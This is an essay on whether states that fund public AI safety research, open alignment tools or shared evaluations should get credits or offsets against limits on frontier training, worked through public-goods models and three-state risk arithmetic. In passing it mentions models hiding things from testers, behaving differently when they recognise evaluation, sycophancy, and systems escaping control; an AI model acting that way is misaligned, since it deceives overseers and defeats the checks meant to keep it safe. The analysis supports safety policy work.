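# Crediting states for reducing AI risk: whether safety contributions can offset frontier AI development

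## What it would mean to credit a state for reducing AI risk

Governments that agree to address a shared danger must decide how much each will do. For artificial intelligence (AI), one natural rule would put the heaviest duties on the states that most increase the risk of a global catastrophe, for instance through an AI system that escapes human control or helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction. These states often also fund work that makes AI safer. A credit is recognition, under an agreement, that a state has reduced risk. Whether states should get such credits, and what the credits should entitle them to, is unsettled.

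Suppose two companies in a state do frontier development, which means building or training AI systems at or near the most capable level of the day. The state's government also runs a public laboratory, which has written software that helps developers notice when a model is hiding something from its testers. The laboratory has put the software online for anyone to use, and developers in thirty other countries now rely on it. An AI agreement then comes into force that limits the computing power each state may use for training. The state asks for a higher limit, correctly arguing that its software has made the world safer. Its neighbours reply, also correctly, that its companies' training runs are as large as ever.

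### Dividing the burden

The dispute is about burden-sharing, which is how states divide the duties and costs of dealing with a common problem. The best-known rule for this comes from the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which gives states "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning that all have to act but some have to do more than others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) traces the principle to developing countries' fear that emissions limits would hold back their industry and growth. It also cites an argument from past conduct, that the countries of the Global North have used up more than three times their share of the emissions the atmosphere can safely take, while the poorest tenth of the world's people account for less than 1 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions. A state can therefore be asked to do more either because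 it can afford to or because of what it has already done.

For AI, the two grounds apply to nearly the same states. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites figures from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies. The United States, China and the European Union have over half of the world's most powerful data centres. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, while more than 150 countries have none.

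Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) apply the climate principle to AI in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. They led the group that wrote it for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation. They object that developing countries take on heavy compliance duties but have little say over the rules, and propose a "differentiated responsibility-sharing mechanism". This would set each country's duties according to its development level, its technological capacity and its "governance foundation" (roughly, its existing laws and institutions for overseeing AI). Leading developers would be responsible for assessing and governing the risks of frontier models. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite the climate principle and the World Trade Organization's easier terms for developing countries as precedents.

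All three criteria describe a state's capabilities rather than its risk contribution, which is the amount by which its activity changes the probability of a global AI catastrophe. Technological capacity may be a rough proxy for that contribution. There are also no credits for lowering risk. The closest mechanism is a regular review of how far each country takes part in global AI governance, with consequences for its reputation. There is also a financing idea under which creditors would forgive part of a country's debt if it met preset development targets. This resembles an offset because a country that performs well owes less, but it reduces financial debt in return for technological progress.

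### What states had agreed by late 2026

A crediting rule needs a duty to apply to, and recent AI diplomacy has produced few. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two countries set up a dialogue on AI, which the White House prefers to call "super intelligence", and that it was to meet by November. A ChinaTechNews.com article, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), quotes both governments as saying they will exchange views on risks and benefits and open a channel for AI incidents. Before the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the talks should help the two sides share best practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Sharing test methods could well lower risk in both countries, but the announced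 terms attach no reward to it.

Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains this understanding, and President Trump has said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI. The two governments seem far from agreeing on a training ceiling with a schedule of credits.

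The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first session is scheduled for July 2026 in Geneva, is what Camelli and de Mooij call a "non-negotiating format", where governments, companies and scientists compare practices without drafting binding treaties. Camelli and de Mooij would like it to lead to a roadmap with annexes that governments could negotiate. One proposed annex mentions a "credit mechanism", but it is meant to widen access to computing power, data and skills and is unrelated to risk reduction.

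Talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for longer, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. In November 2026 the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules, according to the Associated Press account in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The talks run by consensus, so any country can block a text. A crediting rule negotiated in a forum like that would need the agreement of even the states with nothing to gain from it.

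One binding treaty already exists, the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The announced terms of the US–China dialogue, the UN forum and the weapons talks contain no rule for crediting states. This finding does not cover the detailed text of the convention, the outcome of the Geneva session or unpublished government drafts, so such a rule could still exist there or elsewhere.

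### Why states under-supply safety

The case for giving credits at all starts from the economic idea of a public good, which is something that people can use without leaving less for others ("non-rivalrous") and from which nobody can be shut out ("non-excludable"). A stable climate is an example. Fish in the open ocean are not, because every catch leaves fewer, and a satellite network is not, because its owner can refuse service. Blomquist and colleagues find that much safety knowledge fits the definition. Once a laboratory has published a method for testing models, a hundred countries can use it as easily as one. The chips, money and specialists that go into safety research do not fit, because they are scarce and their owners can withhold them.

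Scientists from China and the West met in Venice in September 2024 and, in a joint statement, asked governments to recognise AI safety as a global public good. Gardels reproduces the statement in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

Goods of this sort tend to be scarce because states have an incentive to free-ride. For example, if a testing tool costs $10 million to build and spares each of five states $4 million in expected harm, the group gains $20 million for a $10 million outlay. But a state that builds the tool alone spends $10 million to avoid $4 million in harm, so it does better to wait for another state to pay. Rivalry worsens the problem because, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, a state may hold back from safety work for fear that its competitor is putting the same resources into offensive AI or economic advantage. A state may also build the tool but keep it secret to protect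 a technical lead. The state with the public laboratory therefore made two choices, to write the software and to release it, and a credit could encourage either.

But if one state alone stood to gain $12 million in the example, it would build the tool whatever the others did. The economist Mancur Olson called actors in this position a "privileged group", and Blomquist and colleagues think great powers may be in this position for some global public goods, perhaps including AI safety. A credit would then reward a great power for something it was going to do anyway.

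Four kinds of contribution are the likeliest candidates for credits:

- Public safety research consists of openly published findings about how AI systems fail and how developers can prevent it.
- Open alignment tools are free software and methods for making a model pursue the aims that its developers intend.
- Shared evaluations are tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour that states run together, or whose methods and results they pass to one another.
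- Defensive technologies protect people and infrastructure against harmful AI, for instance by finding and closing security holes before an attacker can use them.

### What a credit can be good for

People who say that a state "deserves credit" for such work can mean very different things. In the mildest sense, other states reward the contributor with praise or money but don't change its duties. The reputation review in Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's framework could work this way if the reviewers considered safety contributions. The state with the public laboratory might get a grant to cover the cost of its software, but the ceiling on its training would stay the same.

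A credit can also count towards a duty to contribute. The scientists in Venice proposed independent funds for safety and verification research, supported by states, philanthropists and companies, which should eventually reach a third of AI research and development. If governments made this a national duty, a state that spends $30 billion a year on AI research and development would owe $10 billion of safety work. A public safety laboratory that costs $1 billion a year would count as a contribution in kind, leaving $9 billion to find. This kind of credit is hardly controversial in principle, although accountants would disagree about which projects count as safety work.

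An offset is a credit that goes further, cancelling part or all of the duties that follow from the risk a state creates. In return for the $1 billion laboratory, the state could do more frontier development, with a ceiling of, say, 110 units of computing power where the agreement otherwise allows 100.

The difference is clearest when the software turns out to be useless. If the grant was a reward, some money has been wasted. If the laboratory was credited towards the $10 billion, the world is $1 billion short of real safety work. If it was counted as an offset, the state has been allowed to train larger models in return for nothing, and if those models are dangerous, everybody is worse off than with no credit scheme. Offsets are also harder to calculate. Governments can measure both the contribution owed to a fund and the credit against it in dollars, but to grant an offset they have to convert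 software into computing power, and the two can be compared only by their effects on risk.

Governments with large AI industries have an interest in blurring these distinctions. Such a government may well be right that it pays for more safety research than any other, and it could easily go on to argue that the ceiling should therefore not apply to it.

### The argument for offsets

Spelled out, the argument for letting a contribution cancel a limit has four premises.

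1. The contribution lowers the risk of a global AI catastrophe.
2. The parties to the agreement can measure the reduction and attribute it to the state.
3. They can subtract the reduction from the risk that the state creates.
4. Subtracting it is fair.

Therefore the state owes less.

How much credits reduce a state's duties depends on the agreement. In the simplest version, duties rise in proportion to risk. Let *r* be the risk that a state's frontier development adds, *s* the risk that its safety work removes, and *k* the duty per unit of risk. Without credits, the state owes *k* × *r*. With full offsets, it owes *k* × (*r* − *s*). Suppose *r* is 2 percentage points and *s* is half a point. The state's net risk contribution is then 1.5 points, and its duties fall by a quarter. Whenever *s* is larger than *r*, the state owes nothing, however much frontier training it does, which many people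 will find hard to accept.

Rewarding a state requires only the first premise, and can be justified even if there is some doubt about it. Counting a state's work towards a duty to contribute also requires enough record-keeping to establish who did the work. Only an offset requires all four premises, so an objection that rules out offsets may not affect the milder forms of credit.

Each premise has its critics. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which work on safety also makes AI systems more powerful. For example, better methods for interpreting a model's internal workings might improve oversight but also make riskier applications possible. They consider incident-response plans and shutdown mechanisms fairly easy to separate from capability research, but not technical alignment research. They also warn of "safety-washing", where developers describe capability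 advances in the language of safety. A scheme that rewards safety work with training rights would make this more tempting.

Measuring a state's contribution means comparing the world with one in which the state never made it, a comparison that has proved difficult for carbon offsets. Subtracting that contribution from the risk the state creates works if global risk is the sum of national risks. But Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn of a "barrel effect", by which a regulatory gap in any one country can grow into a danger for all. If the least safe state alone determines the outcome, software that never reaches that state offsets none of the risk.

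The fairness of an offset depends on which states it excuses from their duties. Blomquist and colleagues worry that the language of global public goods may make the leading developers and states less accountable, and an offset would formalise this in an agreement. It would also favour states able to earn credits, mostly those with frontier laboratories and large data centres. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's scheme treats technological capacity as a reason to expect more of a state, whereas offsets would let a state use that capacity to shed its duties. A defender can answer that countries without data centres also benefit from free safety software, perhaps more than anyone, and would lose if the state providing it stopped publishing. That is a serious reply, but only where the state publishes because of the credit.

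## How national risks combine, and what that does to a credit

To calculate an offset, governments have to know how the risks of different states combine. When free software makes one country's AI industry safer, the danger to the world may fall by the same amount, by slightly less or not at all.

Economists faced the same problem with public goods. They used to assume that the amount available to everybody is the sum of what each person supplies. In a 1983 article, Jack Hirshleifer described two other possibilities. In the weakest-link case, the smallest contribution sets the amount for everybody. In his 1985 correction to that article, *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer writes this as *X* = min *x*ᵢ, where *X* is the amount the community enjoys and *x*ᵢ is what member *i* contributes. In the best-shot case, the largest contribution sets the amount, so *X* = max *x*ᵢ.

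Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the three cases with a city that depends on its walls. If the strength of a single wall depends on the builders' combined effort, their contributions add up. If the enemy can climb over the wall at its lowest point, only the lowest stretch matters. If the city has several walls and only the highest counts, the outcome depends on the best builders.

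The way national efforts combine affects which states have a reason to shirk. In Varian's model, when efforts add up or only the best one counts (the best-shot rule), the person with the most to gain relative to the cost does all the work and everyone else free-rides. When the lowest effort determines the result (the weakest-link rule), people match one another's efforts up to the level that suits the least willing, since anything more is wasted. The theory therefore predicts the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found strong support for this in experiments. So rewarding a breakthrough may be worthwhile, because each state that could make it is tempted to wait for another to do so. But rewarding careful states for becoming even more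 careful does no good if the least careful state determines the result.

Barrett's 2007 book *Why Cooperate?* applies the three cases to states and calls them "single best efforts", "aggregate efforts" and "weakest links". Anomaly's 2009 review, also titled *Why Cooperate?*, gives an example of each. One country with the right missile could deflect an asteroid and save everybody. Slowing climate change requires the efforts of many countries but not all, since Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter. Eradicating polio requires the efforts of every country.

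Blomquist and colleagues sort AI safety work in the same way. They class common standards for safety assessment as an aggregate effort, because if too few countries take part, developers may move to those with lighter rules. Basic safety and monitoring wherever people build or deploy AI is their weakest-link case. Their best-shot candidates are advances in robustness or in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software behaves as specified. But states' use of a best-shot discovery can still be a weakest-link problem, so a project's category doesn't determine how much credit it deserves.

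### Three states and one tool

The differences are easier to see in an invented example in which three states, A, B and C, develop frontier AI. Each year, A's development has a 4 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe, B's 2 per cent and C's 1 per cent. One of the states publishes a safety tool that cuts the risk from any state that adopts it by a quarter, to 3 per cent for A, 1.5 per cent for B and 0.75 per cent for C. The example assumes that the states otherwise develop AI as before. In practice, they might take more risks because the technology has become safer (risk compensation), which would reduce the benefits described below.

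Write *a*, *b* and *c* for the three national risks. If risk is additive, global risk is their sum:

*a* + *b* + *c* = 4% + 2% + 1% = 7%

Once everybody has adopted the tool, the combined risk is 5.25 per cent. A reduction counts the same wherever it occurs, so cutting the risk by half a percentage point in B is as good as doing so in A.

If the risks are independent, each state can cause the catastrophe by itself, and whether one does so has no bearing on whether another does. The world gets through the year only if all three states do, so global safety is the product of the three chances of no disaster, and global risk is what remains:

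1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*) = 1 − 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 6.86%

With the tool in use everywhere, it falls to 5.17 per cent.

Under a weakest link, the least safe state alone sets global risk. Hirshleifer's minimum becomes a maximum here, because the state with the least safety is the one with the most risk:

max(*a*, *b*, *c*) = 4%

The tool lowers global risk from 4 per cent to 3 per cent if A adopts it. If A declines, the risk stays at 4 per cent, whatever B and C do.

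These formulas assume different degrees of overlap between national failures. Adding is exact if no two states can cause the catastrophe in the same year. The independent rule lets failures coincide only by chance. The weakest-link formula fits complete overlap, where any conditions bad enough to defeat C's safeguards would also defeat B's and A's. Whatever the overlap, the chance that at least one state causes a catastrophe lies between the risk of the worst state and the sum of all the states' risks, which in the example is between 4 and 7 per cent.

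At low probabilities the additive and independent rules give almost the same answer, so negotiators could reasonably use the additive rule, which is simpler. The results diverge over longer periods. If the yearly risks stay the same for ten years, addition gives 70 per cent, while the independent rule gives about 51 per cent, or 41 per cent with the tool. The independent rule gives a lower figure because a catastrophe in one state matters less if another state was going to cause one anyway. With yearly risks of 40 per cent in A and 20 per cent in B, removing one percentage point of risk in C would lower global risk by only about half a point. C's safety work is therefore worth more when A and B are safer.

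### When one failure is enough

Under a strict weakest link, improvements outside the worst state have no value. People often call a danger a weakest-link problem because a single failure anywhere would harm everybody, but that is a much weaker claim, and it describes independent risks.

Suppose only B adopts the tool. Additive risk falls from 7 to 6.5 per cent and independent risk from 6.86 to 6.39 per cent, because B could have caused the catastrophe and is now less likely to. Weakest-link risk stays at 4 per cent because B is not the least safe state.

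Barrett uses the term "weakest link" loosely in a chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). He applies it to defence against bioterrorism because a pathogen released in any country would leave all the others vulnerable. But if terrorists are equally likely to strike in any of a hundred countries, better security in one of them removes about a hundredth of the danger, even if that country was never the worst guarded. Disease eradication, another of Barrett's examples, is a true weakest-link good, because a disease that survives in one country is not eradicated, even if every other country has eliminated it.

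Blomquist and colleagues reason about AI the way Barrett reasons about bioterrorism. They classify basic safety in all jurisdictions as a weakest-link problem because unsafe development anywhere could create risks for everyone. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's "barrel effect" can be read the same way. These arguments are good reasons to want every state to meet basic standards, but they don't justify refusing credit to a state that lowers risk somewhere other than the least safe place.

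If protection against a danger depends on the weakest link, credits may be the wrong instrument. Varian compares legal rules for making people take enough care. Where efforts add up, strict liability works if the person who can prevent a failure most cheaply pays for the others' losses. In the weakest-link case it generally fails, because several people have to take care at once. Varian's remedy is a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of due care and only those who fall below it pay. The equivalent for AI would be a minimum safety standard for every state with frontier development. A state that missed it could not make up for that by doing more than expected elsewhere.

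### When a tool makes up for its maker's development

Suppose that C made the tool. Without C's frontier development, additive risk would be 6 per cent. With that development, and with the tool in use everywhere, it is 5.25 per cent. The world is safer with both than with neither, so C has offset the risk it creates. If A had made the identical tool, it would not have offset its own risk, because 5.25 per cent is well above the 3 per cent that B and C produce on their own.

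The break-even point follows from a short calculation. Let *T* be total risk without the tool, *m* the part of it that comes from the tool's maker, and *f* the fraction by which the tool cuts each adopter's risk. If everybody adopts the tool, total risk is *T* × (1 − *f*). If the maker had neither developed frontier AI nor published the tool, it would be *T* − *m*. The tool makes up for the development if

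*T* × (1 − *f*) ≤ *T* − *m*, which simplifies to *f* ≥ *m* / *T*.

So the tool has to cut risk by a fraction at least as large as its maker's share of the total. That share is 4/7 (57 per cent) for A, 2/7 (29 per cent) for B and 1/7 (14 per cent) for C. The independent rule gives nearly the same thresholds.

This is awkward for the states most likely to ask for an offset. The largest developers may well have the best safety researchers, but they also have the most risk to offset. A discovery that would offset C's risk several times over might not fully offset A's. A rule that gives states equal credit for the same tool would have to leave A with a large remaining duty.

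The calculation treats the tool and the development as a package. C could in principle publish the tool and stop its own frontier development, which would reduce global risk to 4.5 per cent. A package that passes the break-even test does no net harm, but the world may still be able to get the tool without accepting the development.

Whether states adopt a safety tool matters as much as how good it is. When all three states use C's tool, it removes 1.75 points of risk. Only 0.25 points of that is risk arising in C. The other 1.5 points, including 1 point from A, are spillover, the part of a contribution's effect that falls on risk arising in other states. If A declines the tool, perhaps because it distrusts a rival's software, additive risk falls only to 6.25 per cent. Without C's development it would be 6 per cent, so C's offset fails even though C has done nothing differently. If only B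 and C use the tool, it has to cut their risk by a third for the offset to succeed, because they account for 3 points together and C has to remove 1.

| Rule | No tool | All states adopt | A declines | No development by C, no tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 7% | 5.25% | 6.25% | 6% |
| Independent | 6.86% | 5.17% | 6.15% | 5.92% |
| Weakest link | 4% | 3% | 4% | 4% |

A state can receive substantial credit even if its offset doesn't cancel all the risk it adds. If duties rise in proportion to net risk, C gets credit for the 0.75 points that it removes against the 1 point that it adds, and its duty falls by three-quarters. That may be reasonable, since C did lower the risk in B and at home. But it makes C's duty depend heavily on whether A's government accepts the tool. Governments drafting an agreement would have to choose between crediting C when it publishes the tool, which overstates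 the benefit if A refuses, and waiting to see who adopts it, which makes C's credit depend on decisions it can't control.

Under a weakest link, C has nothing to offset, because global risk is 4 per cent with or without its development. C's tool lowers global risk by a full percentage point if A adopts it, but has no effect if A declines, even if B uses it in every laboratory. A's development adds 2 percentage points, because without it global risk would be B's 2 per cent. To offset that, a tool made by A would have to halve A's risk.

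The states would be unlikely to agree on the rule, because it changes what they owe. If duties follow risk contributions, B and C owe nothing under a weakest-link rule. A needs a 50 per cent cut instead of the 57 per cent required under the additive rule, but it becomes the only state that owes anything. It would probably prefer a rule that spreads the burden.

### A discovery that others have to adopt

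Now suppose that B later publishes its own tool, which does the same job as C's but cuts risk by only a fifth. No state gains from switching to it. If the tools cut risk by *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, and states can't usefully combine them, the best available cut is max(*f*₁, *f*₂, ...), which is the best-shot rule. B's tool has not lowered anybody's risk, but a scheme that rewards spending would still credit B, which may have spent as much as C and done equally honest work.

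The best tool's effect then depends on who uses it. Let *f* be the fraction by which the best tool cuts risk, and suppose each state uses it in some share of its frontier development. A state's remaining risk is its original risk × (1 − *f* × share). If the states form a weakest link, global risk is the highest of these remaining risks. When A uses C's tool in half of its frontier development, A's risk is 4% × (1 − 0.25 × 0.5), or 3.5%, which is also the global risk.

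The way national risks combine affects which contributions deserve credit. If A declines the tool, improving it so that it cuts risk by 40 per cent instead of 25 per cent leaves global risk at 4 per cent. Persuading A to adopt the original version lowers global risk to 3 per cent. The persuader may therefore contribute more than the inventor of the better version, but an agreement that credits only research would give the persuader nothing. Because the reduction requires both C's discovery and A's adoption, the parties would also have to decide how to divide the credit.

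Polio has the same structure. According to Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, a private American foundation funded the research behind the two main vaccines, whose developers had American patients in mind. Countries everywhere could then use the knowledge, so discovery was a best shot. Eradication is a weakest link, because one country where the virus persists can undo the work of the rest. Smallpox shows that adoption can be the part that needs outside help. Some poor countries lacked the means to eliminate the disease, and international assistance came to roughly $100 million, though these countries still bore about two-thirds of the cost within their borders. Eradicating smallpox saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, so Barrett thinks it may have been the best investment ever made in a global public good.

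In AI, too, the use of safety methods lags behind knowledge of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. It argues that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability to make developers adopt good practice. If that is right, a credit for developing yet another way to test models may improve safety less than a credit for getting a reluctant developer to use an existing one.

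The comparison with disease has a limit. Anomaly notes that weakest-link goods give every country a reason to invest in the stability of others, because failed states can be the weak links. That suggests aiding poor or badly governed countries. But in the example the weak link is A, the largest developer, which presumably has plenty of money and engineers. If A rejects the tool out of rivalry or secrecy, aid won't help, and C may need to let A's experts inspect the code or allow a neutral body to maintain it.

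### When only the winner can cause the disaster

In a race to build a very powerful AI system, the danger may come only from the state that gets there first. Global risk is then an average of the national risks, weighted by each state's chance of winning:

*x* × *a* + *y* × *b* + *z* × *c*

Here *x*, *y* and *z* are the chances that A, B and C win, and they add up to 1. Each national figure is now the risk of a disaster if that state wins. Suppose A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, B 30 per cent and C 10 per cent. Global risk is then 3.1 per cent. It falls to 2.3 per cent if every state adopts the tool, and to 2.9 per cent if A declines.

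Oddly, this rule gives C a negative risk contribution. If C leaves the race and the others carry on as before, A wins with a chance of two-thirds and B with a chance of one-third, and global risk rises to 3.3 per cent. C's development was making the world safer even without the tool, because it reduced the chance that a more dangerous state would win, so under the rule C has nothing to offset.

Any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make this argument, but if several do, they can't all be right. The argument also depends on A and B ignoring C. If C's presence makes them hurry, C may be adding to the danger.

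Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let competitors react to one another. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Two formulas describe what they get for it:

- performance = productivity × (computing power for performance)^β
- odds of safety = productivity × (computing power for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

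The odds of safety are the chance that a developer causes no disaster divided by the chance that it causes one. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power, and each formula has its own productivity factor. The most important number is θ (theta), which measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. If θ is zero, greater capability doesn't affect the difficulty of making a system safe, and if θ is negative, greater capability makes it easier.

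A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance. If there is no disaster, the winner gets a prize worth 1 and the others get nothing. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every developer suffers a loss. In either case, every developer pays for its computing power. Jensen and colleagues calculate global safety in two ways. When risks are independent, they multiply together every developer's chance of not causing a disaster. When only the winner can cause a disaster, they use the weighted average above.

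They then change the price of computing power, either for every developer or for just one, and use a computer to search for a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of spending plans in which no developer would gain by changing its own plan while the others keep theirs.

Two of their findings hold under both rules. The first is that when the developers are identical, more expensive computing power makes the world safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β. With α and β both at 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. Above the threshold, adding computing power to safety and performance in equal proportion makes systems more dangerous, so a higher price helps. The second is that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rivals can then hardly compete and it can turn its attention to safety. Jensen and colleagues add that this holds only if developers want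 performance in order to win. A developer that valued performance for its own sake might keep pursuing it.

Smaller subsidies are harder to aim, and the best developer to support depends on how risks combine.

| How the developers differ | Independent risks | Only the winner can cause a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| One is more productive at performance | Support the less productive one if θ is low, the more productive one if θ is high enough | Support the more productive one if θ is above −1 |
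| One thinks safety is harder to achieve | No general rule | Support that developer if the difference in beliefs is large enough |
| One expects a disaster to cost it more | Support the other one if θ is low; unclear if θ is higher | Much the same, but with an exception near θ = 0 |

The productivity results show why the rule matters. When θ is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety, but cheaper computing power for the stronger one widens its lead, and the weaker one cuts corners to keep up. That carelessness counts in full under independent risks, because the weaker developer can cause a disaster without winning. It matters less if only the winner can cause one, because the weaker developer seldom wins. When θ is high, both developers neglect safety under competitive pressure, and helping the stronger one eases some of that pressure on it. In the case that Jensen and colleagues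 plot, where one developer is twice as productive and a subsidy halves the price, giving no subsidy is safest once θ is very high.

The model supports subsidizing the developer that worries most about safety if only the winner can cause a disaster and the other developer thinks safety is trivially easy. When the two differ only moderately, this subsidy can backfire, because the less careful developer responds to the new competition by neglecting safety further, and the careful one may not be able to compensate. Subsidizing the less careful developer instead can reduce the competitive pressure on it, and the careful one won't give up as much safety to catch up.

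Jensen and colleagues tested these claims numerically instead of proving them. They solved the model for many combinations of values and accepted a claim if it held in every case. They call the results "robust observations about the model's behavior", but a combination they did not try could contradict them. The model is also simple. Developers choose once, at the same moment, and none can enter or leave the race. Each developer's safety spending protects only its own system, so the model has no equivalent of C's public tool.

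The results are still relevant to offsets because a higher ceiling on training, like a subsidy, lets one competitor use more computing power. Suppose C has an excellent safety record and receives a higher ceiling in return for its tool. If A and B respond by cutting corners, the reward may add more risk than the tool removed. When risks are independent in the model, helping the more safety-minded competitor is not necessarily the better choice. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the research, suggests that attaching conditions, such as a discount for developers that pass a safety audit, is probably much better. An offset is also conditional, but on a contribution the state has already made. An audit would cover the systems the state builds with the extra computing power, which are the source of the new risk.

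### Which rule fits which danger

For loss of control, meaning an AI system that escapes its operators and can't be stopped, the best starting assumption is that national risks are independent. Such a system could come from any state with frontier developers, so making one state's systems safer reduces the risk from one possible source. When yearly risks are low, adding the national figures gives a good enough estimate of global risk. Under this assumption, C deserves some credit even if A declines its tool. But frontier developers use similar methods, and a shared flaw could cause them to fail in the same circumstances. If the circumstances that defeat the most careful developer would always have defeated the least careful one first, global risk is lower, closer to the weakest-link figure, and progress in B and C is worth less than the independent formula implies.

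Misuse is closer to a true weakest-link problem. Somebody who wants help building a biological weapon needs only one model that is capable enough and poorly enough guarded. If this person can choose freely among the models of A, B and C, the attempt's success depends on the least guarded one. A tool that strengthens the safeguards in B and C is then of no use while A's model remains open to abuse. A state whose models are too weak to help an attacker does not count, though it may become the weakest link when its models improve. Attackers also rarely have a completely free choice. They may not know which model has the poorest safeguards, or may be unable to access it, so better protection elsewhere still has some value.

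The winner-only rule fits a race if the danger comes from a single decisive system. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) offers a related model in which two firms compete and the risk depends on the leader's progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed rate. There is no danger while the most advanced system stays below the threshold. Once the system is above it, the yearly chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits depends on how far above it the system is. A trailing firm adds no risk directly, but it may push the leader to advance faster. Under some conditions, the only stable outcome is that both firms race forever.

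Nobody in that model can make the threshold rise faster, so it leaves out the kind of work that a credit would reward. Still, risk in the model grows with how far the leader is past the threshold, and each further step adds no more risk than the one before, so narrowing the gap by a given amount removes the most risk when the leader is only just past the threshold. If the model is right, a safety breakthrough by a trailing state, which helps only if the leader uses it, is worth more early in a race than after the leader has pulled far ahead.

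All three dangers may exist in the same year, and one tool can affect each differently. Suppose C's tool both helps developers keep control of their systems and strengthens safeguards against misuse, and each danger on its own has the percentages in the example. If B and C adopt the tool and A does not, the risk of losing control falls by about 0.7 percentage points. The risk of misuse doesn't fall at all if attackers can switch to A's model. In that case, C has a fair claim to credit against its duties on loss of control, but not against its duties on misuse.

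## Public safety research and open alignment tools

In the example of states A, B and C, we assumed that the safety tool cut every adopter's risk by a quarter. Real safety research has no such figure, and some of it may not lower risk at all. A published finding or a free tool makes the world safer only if the underlying research is correct, other people can access it, frontier developers use it, and the systems they release then behave better.

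### From a published result to a safer system

Discovery can fail because a method that works in one test may not work in others. Researchers usually measure safety with benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions or tasks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. When the agents tried to improve the score on a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. In the main experiments, the agents had to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once.

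Researchers may keep a good method secret, or publish a description that few people can put into practice. Working software is easier for others to adopt. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, released the code for an agent that repairs safety failures in language models with little human help. These failures include sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Whether developers adopt a safety feature depends largely on its drawbacks. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, expect developers to weigh these, including any loss of performance, against the feature's benefits. Research that reduces the drawbacks can therefore lower risk even if it fixes no particular fault. But by the same reasoning, methods that improve the product will spread quickly whether or not they make it safer, while a method that makes the product worse may never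 be used outside the laboratory.

Even a method that developers have adopted may not change how their systems behave after release. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, admits that its pre-release audits did not detect misalignment as severe as it later found. It has since added tests for that behaviour. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, which makes good scores harder to trust.

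These uncertainties compound. For example, a method might have a 50 per cent chance of working outside the laboratory. If it works, it cuts the risk from any system that uses it by 10 per cent, and developers responsible for 60 per cent of global risk adopt it. The expected reduction is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 3 per cent of global risk. In the three-state example, additive risk would fall from 7 to 6.79 per cent.

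### The capability side effect

Safety work can also raise risk by making AI systems more capable or easier to build as well as safer. This added risk is the work's capability side effect.

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People mark the better of two answers from a language model, over many pairs. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. This gave developers a practical way to steer a language model's behavior, such as getting it to follow instructions or refuse to help with a crime.

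It also made the models more useful, because people who compare answers prefer working code and accurate summaries. As Hendrycks and Mazeika put it, "users prefer smarter models". They argue that researchers who claim to be teaching a model human values are often teaching it to do tasks well. People will pay for a model that does tasks well and follows instructions, and the revenue can finance larger models.

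It is hard to say whether training models with human feedback has lowered global risk. A defender can argue that companies would have built capable models anyway, and that a model that usually obeys its developers is less dangerous than one nobody can steer. A critic can answer that companies also had strong commercial reasons to develop the method, so public research on it mainly made a more marketable product available sooner. If both are right, the method did some good, but a state that had paid for it would deserve little credit, because companies would soon have developed it themselves.

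The three-state example gives an idea of how large a side effect has to be before it matters. Let *f* be the fraction by which a tool cuts an adopter's risk, as before, and *g* the fraction by which the extra capability raises it. The adopter's new risk is

old risk × (1 − *f*) × (1 + *g*)

C's tool has an *f* of 25 per cent, so it lowers the adopter's risk as long as *g* is less than a third. But even if every state uses the tool, it offsets C's own development only if *g* is no more than about 14 per cent. With *g* at 20 per cent, additive risk is 6.3 per cent, which is lower than the 7 per cent without the tool but higher than the 6 per cent without C's development.

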